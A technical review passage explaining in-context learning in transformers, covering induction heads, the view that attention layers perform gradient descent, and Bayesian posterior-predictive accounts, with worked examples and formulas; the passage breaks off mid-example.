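# Mechanistic and computational-level explanations of in-context learning in transformers

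## In-context learning and the levels at which it can be explained

A model learns in context when it adapts its predictions to examples in its prompt while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. Large language models do this, and so do much smaller networks that researchers train on artificial tasks. The networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

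Explanations of in-context learning fall into two families. One describes the steps the network carries out on the examples. The best-known proposal of this kind is that the steps amount to gradient descent, the procedure that ordinarily trains a network's weights. The other family describes what function the network computes and why that function suits the task, either as Bayesian inference about which task the prompt contains or as compression of the prompt. The two kinds of explanation may be compatible, since the steps described by one could be how the network computes the function described by the other.

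Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate the ability with a short prompt of French words and English translations:

> maison → house, chat → cat, chien →

A capable language model continues with "dog", although the prompt contains no instruction to translate. If the pairs had matched each French word with its plural, the same network would have had to continue differently, with the same weights. The two cases differ in their activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes during a forward pass, which is one run from input to prediction. The adaptation disappears when the examples are removed. It is less clear how much learning this involves. As Garg and colleagues point out, a language model might learn a new task from the examples, or it might use them to identify the right task among the many it already met in training.

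Some authors use "in-context learning" more broadly. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) use it to mean any fall in prediction error as the context grows. They measure it as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th (a token is a word or a piece of a word). Garg and colleagues use the narrower sense, learning a task from examples, and call it the standard one.

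### The parts of a transformer

A transformer turns each token into a vector and then revises these vectors layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. Every component reads from the stream and adds its result back in. If $h$ is the stream before a layer, and one leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the layer computes

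$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

The residual stream at any depth is the original token vectors plus the outputs of all earlier components, so researchers can study what each component contributed.

Attention is the part that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel. At each position $j$ a head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to obtain a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The match between the query at $j$ and the key at an earlier position $i$ determines how much of the value at $i$ the head copies to $j$:

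$$a_{ji} = \frac{\exp(q_j^\top k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_j^\top k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \Delta h_j = P\sum_i a_{ji}\, v_i .$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors and $P$ is a learned output matrix. The exponential-and-divide operation is the softmax, which makes the weights positive and sum to one. A head "attends to" position $i$ when $a_{ji}$ is large. The feedforward block (the MLP in the formula above) then computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$ separately at each position, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function.

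Much of the theory of in-context learning concerns a simplified version, linear attention. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, obtain it by deleting the softmax:

$$\Delta h_j = P\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q_j) = P\Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big) q_j .$$

The output is a sum of values weighted by plain dot products. The second form shows why linear attention appeals to engineers as well as theorists. The whole context enters through one matrix of fixed size, which the network updates by adding $v_t k_t^\top$ for each new token, so memory and work per token do not grow with the length of the text. Many current variants keep such a running memory and add a rule for decaying old content, according to *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026).

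A fixed-size memory, such as the one in linear attention, cannot in general reproduce softmax attention exactly, as *SWGDN* (2026) notes, so a theorem about linear attention does not automatically hold for the networks that people use. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings on linear attention to explain only a limited part of a more complex process.

### Induction heads

The best-understood mechanism of in-context learning is the induction head, an attention head that attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in small transformers without feedforward blocks.

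*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, uses the sequence A B C A B to show why a single head is not enough. To predict the next token, the network needs to read from the position holding C, but nothing in C itself matches B. A head in an earlier layer writes information about each token into the position after it, so that the residual stream at C also records "preceded by B". In a later layer, the induction head's query from the final B matches that record, and the head attends to C, copies it and raises C's score as the next token. Since the later head depends on what the earlier one wrote, the circuit needs two layers, and Elhage and colleagues did not find induction heads in one-layer models.

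The rule works for any A and B, so it is an algorithm rather than a table of memorised word pairs. Olsson and colleagues therefore test for it with a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and its output makes that token more likely.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. This includes "fuzzy" induction heads, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones. The study covered 34 transformers and more than 50,000 experiments that disabled individual heads. The evidence was strong in small attention-only models, where disabling induction heads removed much of the in-context learning. For large models the evidence was only correlational, chiefly that induction heads form early in training,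 just as in-context learning sharply improves.

Later work by Barez and colleagues describes induction in larger models as a computation spread over many interacting features, of which induction heads are only a part. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyses how training on a minimal task produces an induction head in a modified transformer. It proves that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weights, and finds that three of those dimensions account for the appearance of the head. The time until the head appears grows with the square of the context length.

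### A task with a known best answer

Copying is easy to recognise, but for most prompts of natural text nobody can write down the best possible prediction. Garg and colleagues therefore trained transformers from scratch on linear regression. For every prompt they draw a fresh hidden weight vector $w$ and a set of inputs $x_i$, all from a standard Gaussian distribution in $d = 20$ dimensions, and compute $y_i = w^\top x_i$. The network receives $k$ examples, each an input $x_i$ followed by its output $y_i$, and then a new input $x_{\text{query}}$, for which it has to output $w^\top x_{\text{query}}$. It never sees $w$. Nor can it store $w$ in its own weights, because the next prompt has a different one, so whatever it learns about $w$ has to come from the examples in front of it. (The vector $w$ belongs to the prompt. The transformer's own weights are a separate thing, and they are frozen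 once training ends.)

This task has a known best achievable answer, which for these noiseless prompts is the least squares fit. The trained network, with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, came close to it at every prompt length. After 20 examples, when least squares recovers $w$ exactly, the network's normalised squared error was 0.02, and after 40 examples it was 0.0006.

Memorisation cannot explain those numbers. Training used about 32 million weight vectors, and Garg and colleagues calculated that a predictor using the best match among them would have an error of about 0.2. When they cut the training set to 10,000 distinct vectors, that predictor's error rose to about 0.5, but the network's error stayed about as low as before.

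The task also makes the network easy to inspect. If the examples are held constant, the network's output depends only on the query, so one can compare the slope of that function with the true $w$. The two aligned almost perfectly when there were 20 or more examples. With fewer, the slope aligned with the part of $w$ that the examples determine.

None of this shows how the network arrives at its answer. A program could reach the least squares solution by inverting a matrix or by making many small corrections, and the outputs would look the same. The findings also may not extend to language models, because a network trained only on Gaussian vectors may work differently.

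### Bayesian terms and the gradient step

Bayesian inference treats the hidden task as an unknown and keeps a probability for every possibility. In the regression task the unknown is $w$. The prior $p(w)$ is the probability of each $w$ before any examples, and the likelihood is the probability of the observed outputs if $w$ were the true vector. For a set of examples $D$ with independent noise,

$$p(D \mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

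Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each $w$ after the examples:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(D \mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'} .$$

To predict a new output, one averages the predictions of all the possible vectors, each weighted by its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive,

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw .$$

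For example, suppose the hidden rule is either "double the number" or "square it", with prior probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. The example 2 → 4 fits both rules equally well, so the posterior equals the prior. For the query 3, the posterior predictive probability is 3/4 for 6 and 1/4 for 9. If the answer turns out to be 9, the posterior probability of squaring becomes 1.

Log loss scores such predictions by $-\log p(y \mid x, D)$, so a confident mistake gives a large loss. In base 2, seeing 9 gives a loss of two bits. When tasks come from the prior, no predictor has a lower expected log loss than the posterior predictive. This is the basic reason to expect Bayesian behaviour from a network trained to predict the next token, since it is trained on the same loss. The argument describes the ideal end point of training, which a real network may not reach.

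Gradient descent involves no probabilities over tasks. It holds a single current guess $W$, measures how badly the guess fits, and moves it in the direction that reduces the misfit fastest. Von Oswald and colleagues measure the misfit by the squared error over $N$ examples. If $e_i = W x_i - y_i$ is the error on example $i$, the loss and one step with step size $\eta$ are

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \lVert e_i\rVert^2, \qquad \Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i e_i\,x_i^\top .$$

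A gradient descent step sums each example's error times its input, so each example changes the estimate in proportion to its error. Linear attention similarly sums values times keys, and the gradient descent account of in-context learning starts from this resemblance.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr argued that we have to understand an information-processing system at three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. An explanation at the computational level states what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds because addition is the only operation that meets all of shoppers' expectations of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the items should not matter, paying for them in two piles should come to the same total, and returning an item should cancel its price.

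The algorithmic level describes how the register represents numbers and the steps it uses to add them. For example, it might use Arabic numerals, add the last digits first and carry. The implementation level describes the physical parts that perform those steps, such as metal wheels or electronic circuits. A child adding on paper may use the same algorithm as the register with entirely different hardware, and a register that works in binary computes the same sums by different steps.

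Rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson developed around 1990, is a method for explaining behaviour at the computational level. The researcher states the system's goal, models the environment to which the system is adapted, assumes as little as possible about its processing limits, and derives the optimal behaviour. The researcher then compares this with actual behaviour in experiments and revises the model where the two differ.

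Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, argue that this approach suits language models because people specified the goal when they wrote the training objective. They give an example from 2024 of a prediction that required no knowledge of GPT-4's internals. A system optimised to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a common string, even on tasks where frequency is irrelevant. GPT-4, now an old model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% when it was 29, which appears less often in text.

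On this scheme, "the model performs Bayesian inference" is usually a computational claim about which predictions the model makes and why they are good. "The model performs gradient descent" is usually an algorithmic claim, and "these attention heads do it" is a claim about implementation. A mechanistic explanation covers both the algorithm and its implementation.

However, terms such as "Bayesian" and "gradient descent" do not by themselves determine the level of an explanation. Ku and colleagues consider a Bayesian model useful even for a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, because the deviations help identify what the other levels must explain. The claim that a network stores a posterior in its activations and updates it after each example is much stronger, and it is algorithmic. An experiment showing only that a network's outputs match those of gradient descent establishes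 something about the function the network computes, but not yet about the steps it takes. Induction heads are also hard to assign to a single level. Ku and colleagues list them under implementation, although "find the earlier match and copy what followed" is an algorithm, and they acknowledge that neural networks blur the distinction between algorithm and implementation.

The phrase "gradient descent" can also be confusing because it may refer to how a network is trained or to what the trained network computes. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, observe that earlier writers applied Marr's levels to training, so the algorithmic level meant the training algorithm. In that sense, gradient descent is trivially the algorithm behind nearly every transformer. The disputed claim is about the trained network, with its weights frozen, and Davies and Khakzar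 point out that we can say little about that network's algorithm without methods for interpreting its activations.

### Decoding a quantity and showing that the network uses it

Probing is the most common of these methods. A researcher records the activations $h$ for many inputs and trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict a property of each input from its activations. A linear probe has the form $\hat{y} = W_{\text{probe}}\,h + b$. If it predicts the property well on new inputs, the activations contain the property in a form that a linear function can extract. In the regression task, the property might be the least squares estimate of $w$.

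A successful probe does not show that the network uses the property. Barez and colleagues caution that the information may be left over from earlier processing, with no later layer using it, and that a powerful probe may compute the property itself. In regression, for example, the activations contain the examples, so a flexible enough probe could do the regression itself. Researchers guard against this by preferring simple probes and by training the same probe on randomly assigned labels to see how much it can learn when there is no real property to find.

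Activation patching tests for use directly, by intervening. The researcher runs the network on an input $x$, replaces the activations of some component $S$ with values $\tilde{h}_S$ from another run, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and measures the change in a score $M$ of the output:

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big).$$

Suppose one regression prompt has the hidden vector $w_A$ and another has $w_B$. If later layers rely on an estimate of the hidden vector carried by a certain activation, then copying that activation from the second run into the first should move the prediction from $w_A^\top x_{\text{query}}$ towards $w_B^\top x_{\text{query}}$. If the prediction does not move, the probe may have found information that the network does not use.

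A second copy of the information may also exist elsewhere and keep the output steady, so a null result from a single patch is weak evidence. A positive result can be too coarse, because a whole activation vector carries many kinds of information, any of which might have caused the change. A more precise test combines probing and patching by swapping only the part of the activation that the probe reads. Barez and colleagues estimate that an identified circuit typically explains only 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

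## The view that the forward pass carries out gradient descent

Von Oswald and colleagues found weights with which linear attention performs exactly one step of gradient descent, then trained networks to see whether they would end up with the same weights. They also hypothesized that, in general, a transformer trained to predict the next item in a sequence learns in context by constructing a loss from the prompt and reducing it by gradient descent during the forward pass.

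A transformer's structure suits gradient descent because each layer adds a correction to the residual stream, and gradient descent improves a guess through repeated corrections.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

The construction stores each example as a single token $(x_j, y_j)$, with the input in one part of the vector and the output in the other. A gradient step changes the weights of a linear model, whereas an attention layer can only change tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues get round this by moving the change from the weights to the data. If a step takes the starting weights $W_0$ to $W_0 + \Delta W$, the new error on example $i$ is

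$$(W_0 + \Delta W)x_i - y_i = W_0 x_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i).$$

Keeping the old weights and subtracting $\Delta W x_i$ from the target therefore has the same effect as changing the weights.

So the layer has to subtract $\Delta W x_j$ from the output part of every token. The key and query matrices keep the input part of a token and erase the rest. The value matrix contains $W_0$ and computes the error of the starting guess, and the output matrix $P$ multiplies by the step size:

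$$k_i = \begin{pmatrix} x_i \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad q_j = \begin{pmatrix} x_j \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v_i = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ W_0 x_i - y_i \end{pmatrix}, \quad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I .$$

With these choices, linear attention leaves the input part of token $j$ unchanged and adds to its output part

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (x_i^\top x_j)\,(W_0 x_i - y_i) = -\Delta W x_j,$$

where $\Delta W$ is exactly the gradient step on the squared error. Only the examples supply keys and values. The query token starts with $-W_0 x_{\text{query}}$ in its output part and ends with $-(W_0 + \Delta W)x_{\text{query}}$. Flipping the sign gives the prediction of the linear model after one step.

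Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), the query 3, a starting weight of 0 and a factor $\eta/N$ of 1/6. (This is a step size of 1/6 if one sums the squared errors instead of averaging them.) The gradient step gives the weight $\tfrac{1}{6}(2\cdot 1 + 3\cdot 2) = \tfrac{8}{6}$, so the prediction for 3 is 4. The attention layer arrives at the same number without ever writing down the weight:

| Example | Key | Value | Key × query | Value × key × query |
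|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | −2 | 3 | −6 |
| (2, 3) | 2 | −3 | 6 | −18 |

The last column sums to −24, and a sixth of that is −4. The layer adds −4 to the 0 in the query's output part, and flipping the sign gives 4.

The same layer also changes the examples' outputs to $2 - \tfrac{8}{6} = \tfrac{2}{3}$ and $3 - \tfrac{16}{6} = \tfrac{1}{3}$, which are the errors left after the first step. A second layer with the same weights uses these errors as its targets and adds $-\tfrac{1}{6}(\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 3 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 6) = -\tfrac{2}{3}$ to the query, so the prediction rises to about 4.67. A second gradient step gives the same prediction, since it moves the weight from 8/6 to 14/9. The least squares prediction is 4.8, and each further layer removes five sixths of the remaining gap.

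A parallel construction by Akyürek and colleagues needs several layers, including feedforward blocks, to carry out one step of gradient descent. The version by von Oswald and colleagues is simple enough to look for in the weights of a trained network.

### Trained layers compared with the construction

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on noiseless regression prompts, each with ten examples in ten dimensions and a new hidden vector. They compared it with the constructed layer, after searching for that layer's best step size. On 10,000 new tasks, they measured how far the two layers' predictions differed. They also compared the layers' sensitivities, the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the query, which for a linear layer are the regression weights it implicitly uses. The two layers agreed almost perfectly on both measures.

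Since different algorithms can give the same outputs, the researchers then examined the weights. The key-query product can be doubled and the value-output product halved without changing the layer's outputs, so they corrected for this rescaling. The trained matrices then visibly matched the constructed ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. The agreement also held outside the training conditions. When the researchers enlarged the inputs or the hidden vectors, the errors of the trained and constructed layers rose together. When they applied each layer repeatedly, both diverged, but with every update scaled by 0.75, both kept improving for 50 steps.

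For one layer this is about as direct as mechanistic evidence gets. However, a single step from zero is a poor test of whether "gradient descent" is the right name for the mechanism. With $W_0 = 0$ the prediction is just

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}),$$

a sum of the example outputs weighted by how similar each input is to the query. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing, and one can describe it without mentioning a loss or an error. The two descriptions come apart only at the second step, where the leftover errors take the place of the outputs. Von Oswald and colleagues make this point themselves, and it means that the deeper networks matter more for their hypothesis.

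Those networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Plain gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, because a step size small enough for the direction of greatest variation hardly moves the guess in the rest. The trained networks reduced the imbalance by changing the inputs as well as the outputs. If the columns of $X$ are the example inputs, each layer replaced $x_j$ with

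$$(I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_j,$$

where $\gamma$ is a learned number. Von Oswald and colleagues call the combined procedure GD++ and describe the change to the inputs as a curvature correction. Where the variation in some direction is $\lambda$ (an eigenvalue of $XX^\top$), the correction turns it into $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$, which shrinks large values more than small ones. With 25 examples per prompt, the eigenvalues ranged from 0.097 to 7.7 across tasks, and the trained network had $\gamma = 0.099$. By this formula the new range is about 0.095 to 1.5, so the ratio of largest to smallest falls from about 80 to about 16.

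A network that applied one layer twice matched GD++ almost perfectly, and its weights again allowed interpolation. In a five-layer network with separate weights for each layer, the predictions matched closely once the researchers tuned $\eta$ and $\gamma$ for every step, but simple interpolation between the weights raised the loss. They suspected that deeper networks have more ways to rescale their weights without changing the output, which the correction did not cover. Until someone finds a better correction, the evidence for the deeper networks comes more from their behaviour than from their weights.

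All these experiments placed an example's input and output in the same token, whereas ordinary prompts place them in separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a two-layer network on alternating input and output tokens, and its loss fell to that of one step of gradient descent rather than two. Just before the loss fell, the first layer's output at each position became sensitive to the neighbouring token. This suggests that the first layer merges each input with its output and the second layer then takes the gradient step. The first head of an induction circuit similarly combines information from adjacent tokens. Training succeeded only when the first layer had a softmax.

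### Why training leads to a gradient step

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* that a single layer of this kind can do no better than one step of gradient descent. They assumed one head of linear attention, inputs and hidden vectors drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and outputs with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Under these assumptions, any weights that minimise the expected squared error produce the prediction $\eta\sum_i y_i x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$, which is one gradient step from zero with a particular step size.

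The proof starts from the best predictor of any kind, which for this data is ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty on large weights. Minimising the training loss amounts to bringing the layer's implied weight vector as close as possible to the ridge solution

$$\hat{w} = (XX^\top + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}Xy .$$

A single linear layer cannot compute the inverse, because its implied weights are only a low-degree polynomial in the examples, but it can compute $Xy = \sum_i y_i x_i$. Rotating the inputs or flipping the sign of all the outputs leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the other terms available to the layer do not help on average. The best implied weights it can produce are therefore a multiple of $Xy$.

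Mahankali and colleagues replaced the linear targets with random nonlinear functions that have the same symmetries, such as neural networks with random Gaussian weights. The optimal layer still computed one step of gradient descent for linear regression, even though a linear model no longer fits the data. In this setting, the layer's limits seem to determine the algorithm more than the task does.

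The distribution of the inputs matters more. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) point out in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that if the inputs have covariance matrix $\Lambda$, one plain step from zero gives a weight vector of roughly $\eta\Lambda w$ instead of $w$. Suppose the inputs have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1. The step then overstates the first weight fourfold relative to the second, and no single step size can correct both. Multiplying the step by $\Lambda^{-1}$ corrects them. Gradient descent with a fixed matrix of this kind is called preconditioned gradient descent.

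Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, derived the optimal matrix for a single linear layer, assuming noiseless outputs, Gaussian inputs with any covariance and hidden vectors from a standard Gaussian. Along an axis where the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$, it multiplies the averaged gradient step from $n$ examples by

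$$a_i = \frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

With many examples, this factor approaches $1/\lambda_i$, the inverse of the variance. With few examples, the second term in the denominator makes the step smaller, because a small sample gives an unreliable estimate of the input distribution. If all $d$ variances equal 1, the factor is $n/(n+d+1)$, or about 0.66 for 40 examples in 20 dimensions. Mahankali and colleagues obtained the plain inverse covariance, up to a scale factor, because they assumed that the hidden vectors have covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$.

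These theorems describe the global minimum of the training loss, which training might not reach. Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, does reach it, given unlimited training data and a suitable random initialization with small weights. The trained layer is robust to noisy outputs and unfamiliar hidden vectors. With training prompts of length $N$ and test prompts of length $M$, its excess error shrinks as $1/M + 1/N^2$, so a longer test prompt cannot remove the error caused by short training prompts.

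The layer fails when the distribution of the inputs changes, because it learns $\Lambda^{-1}$ during training and cannot recompute it from the prompt. If all the inputs in a new prompt are twice as large as before, their covariance is four times as large, and the predictions are about four times too large. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, larger nonlinear transformers performed better under such shifts, especially after training on prompts with varied covariances. A single step with a stored matrix therefore cannot fully explain what larger networks do.

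The theorems are weaker for deeper linear networks. Ahn and colleagues proved that a stack of $L$ layers with suitably restricted weights performs $L$ preconditioned gradient descent steps. They also identified a set of weights, with the inverse covariance in every layer, that contains points where the gradient of the training loss is arbitrarily close to zero. With looser restrictions and equal variances, the corresponding algorithm is GD++. They did not prove that these solutions are optimal, but when they trained three-layer networks on five-dimensional problems, the learned matrices converged to the inverse covariance up to scale and the loss fell almost to zero. Later work has stronger results for looped linear transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly. According to *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026), the lowest-loss solution for these networks performs several preconditioned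 steps, and training provably converges to it.

A single layer can also take several steps of gradient descent if its intermediate results are added to the prompt. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025), a one-layer linear network repeatedly outputs its current estimate of the hidden vector and appends it to the prompt. With these added estimates, the network recovers the vector almost exactly. Without them, it can do no better than one step, which leaves a large error when the number of examples is comparable to the dimension. However, the network was trained on the successive estimates that gradient descent produces, so the result shows that a transformer can learn the algorithm from demonstrations, not that it would find the algorithm on its own.

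### Softmax attention

Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head could not match a gradient step. For a small attention score $z$, the exponential $e^z$ is approximately $1 + z$, but the gradient step needs only the $z$. A second head can subtract the constant, and trained layers with two heads did this, which brought them much closer to matching the gradient step. Researchers have more recently looked instead for the kind of gradient descent that softmax attention itself performs.

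Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, turned from regression to classification. In their main comparison, each prompt contains 100 points on a unit sphere, divided among five classes whose regions change from prompt to prompt. Their account uses kernel gradient descent, which replaces the product $x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$ with another measure of similarity, $k(x_i, x_{\text{query}})$. This amounts to fitting a linear model on a much larger set of features. For vectors of length one, the common Gaussian kernel is

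$$k(x, x') = e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2} = e^{-1/\sigma^2}\, e^{x^\top x'/\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is now the width of the kernel, and the last factor has the form of the numerator in softmax attention. If $y_i$ is a vector with a 1 for the class of example $i$ and 0 elsewhere, one kernel step from zero gives the class scores $\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,k(x_i, x_{\text{query}})$. Softmax attention also divides by the sum of the similarities. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret this division as a learning rate that adapts to the context and becomes smaller when many examples lie close to the query.

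This procedure, with only two fitted parameters (the kernel width and the overall rate), closely reproduced the losses and class probabilities of a trained softmax layer on individual prompts. Without the adaptive rate, accuracy stayed nearly the same but the loss rose, because the predictions were less confident. Some training runs produced a different strategy, in which the layer attended to the examples farthest from the query and ruled out their classes.

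With the adaptive rate, this is gradient descent in a somewhat looser sense. Ordinarily, gradient descent fits a model that can then be applied to any query, but here each query has its own step size. Since there is again only one step from zero, one could equally well describe the same formula as a vote among the examples, weighted by similarity.

Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, avoid this ambiguity, because their network holds an explicit weight vector $\theta$ and updates it at every layer. The task is to separate two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, with a linear boundary. Each example enters as $z_i = y_i x_i$, and the loss on the prompt is

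$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-\theta^\top z_i} .$$

Its gradient is $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-\theta^\top z_i} z_i$. Dividing the gradient by the loss cancels the $1/n$ and leaves

$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} = \sum_i \frac{e^{-\theta^\top z_i}}{\sum_m e^{-\theta^\top z_m}}\; z_i .$$

The right-hand side is softmax attention with query $-\theta$ and with $z_i$ as both key and value. A layer that adds a multiple of it to $\theta$ performs one step of normalized gradient descent without approximation. Examples that the current boundary classifies badly receive the most attention. As the number of layers grows, $\theta$ approaches the direction of the boundary with the widest margin between the classes.

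Zhang and Cao then trained one such layer to imitate a single step of ordinary gradient descent. They proved that, with enough examples per prompt, training converges to weights that instead perform normalized gradient descent on slightly rescaled data. They conclude that transformers may discover algorithms of their own rather than only imitate. A more modest possible explanation is that a softmax layer always divides by a total, so it cannot reproduce the ordinary step exactly. In their training set-up, the initial loss is close to the same constant on almost every prompt ($e^{\sigma^2/2}$ for inputs of variance $\sigma^2$), and dividing by a constant only changes the step size, so the two algorithms nearly coincide on the training data. They differ when one applies the layer repeatedly, because ordinary steps shrink as the loss falls and normalized steps do not shrink in proportion to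 it.

Similar constructions exist outside supervised learning. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) shows that a softmax layer can perform a form of temporal-difference update, a standard way to estimate future reward in reinforcement learning. It also shows that the weights required for this update are among those that minimise a pretraining loss.

### How far the results reach

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small networks trained and tested on the same family of tasks. The strongest theorems cover one-layer networks trained on unlimited prompts with Gaussian data. The tasks also have a natural loss, such as squared error, and an input format that separates examples cleanly. A language model trained on text has neither, and the theorems give no reason to expect training on text to produce the same weights.

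Von Oswald and colleagues extended the account to feedforward blocks by showing that such a block can turn the inputs into nonlinear features, on which the next attention layer takes a gradient step for a linear model. They trained such a network to fit sine waves from ten points, and its predictions closely matched those of a feedforward network whose last layer they had adjusted by one gradient step. But *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) finds that feedforward blocks and depth together allow a much richer class of in-context algorithms than preconditioned gradient descent. A large transformer could therefore use another method even on linear regression, for example a second-order method such as Newton's, which reaches the least squares solution in far fewer steps than gradient descent.

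## The view that the model carries out Bayesian inference

Proponents of the Bayesian account start from the training loss, which is lowest on average for the posterior predictive distribution. A well-trained network should therefore predict as if it weighted each possible task by its probability given the prompt. The account leaves open how the network computes these predictions.

### Why training favours the posterior predictive

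Suppose each training sequence comes from a task $\theta$ with probability $p(\theta)$, and the network never sees $\theta$. Over all tasks, the sequence $x_{1:n}$ then occurs with probability

$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,p(x_{1:n}\mid\theta).$$

A predictor $q$ that assigns a probability to each next item also assigns one to the whole sequence, namely the product of its successive predictions. Its summed log loss is $-\log q(x_{1:n})$. The short proof by Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, compares this with the loss of $\xi$ itself:

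$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[-\log q(x_{1:n}) + \log \xi(x_{1:n})\big] = \mathrm{KL}(\xi \,\|\, q) \ge 0 .$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the right measures how far $q$ is from $\xi$. It cannot be negative: since $\log z \le z-1$, the expected value of $\log(q/\xi)$ is at most $\sum q - \sum \xi$, which is at most 0. It is zero only if $q = \xi$, so $\xi$ is the best predictor. Dividing the probability of a sequence by the probability of its beginning gives the prediction for the next item:

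$$\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,p(x_{<t}\mid\theta)\,p(x_t\mid x_{<t},\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(\theta')\,p(x_{<t}\mid\theta')} = \sum_\theta p(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,p(x_t\mid x_{<t},\theta).$$

This is the posterior predictive distribution. If the loss is squared error, the best prediction is its mean, which is why ridge regression was the ideal predictor in the proof by Mahankali and colleagues.

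The result is older than the debate about transformers. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) derived it for networks with memory in general. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) reports that trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) applies the idea to supervised learning, with transformers that output the posterior predictive for a whole dataset. This approach underlies TabPFN, which *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) describes as the state of the art on small tables of real data.

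The theorem identifies a target function that a real network may not learn. According to Genewein and colleagues, a network reaches it only if some setting of the weights represents the optimal predictor and training finds that setting. The theorem also assumes unlimited data. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) points out that on a finite training set, the loss is lowest for a predictor that reproduces the frequencies of the training sequences, if the network can represent it. Even with unlimited data, the KL divergence weights each sequence by how often it occurs, so a network can come close to the lowest possible loss and still predict badly after unusual prompts.

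The theorem also does not determine the steps of the computation. If a coin's bias (its probability of heads) is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the posterior predictive probability of heads after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. A program can compute this from two counts without representing a distribution over biases. Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, on this task, and its internal states formed a lattice much like a grid of head and tail counts. They add that training runs with different random starting weights can produce different internal state machines for the same task.

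### Two coins and two priors

Suppose that every training sequence comes from one of two coins, with biases of 0.8 and 0.2, and that the two are equally likely. After heads, heads, tails, the likelihoods are

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.128 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.032 .$$

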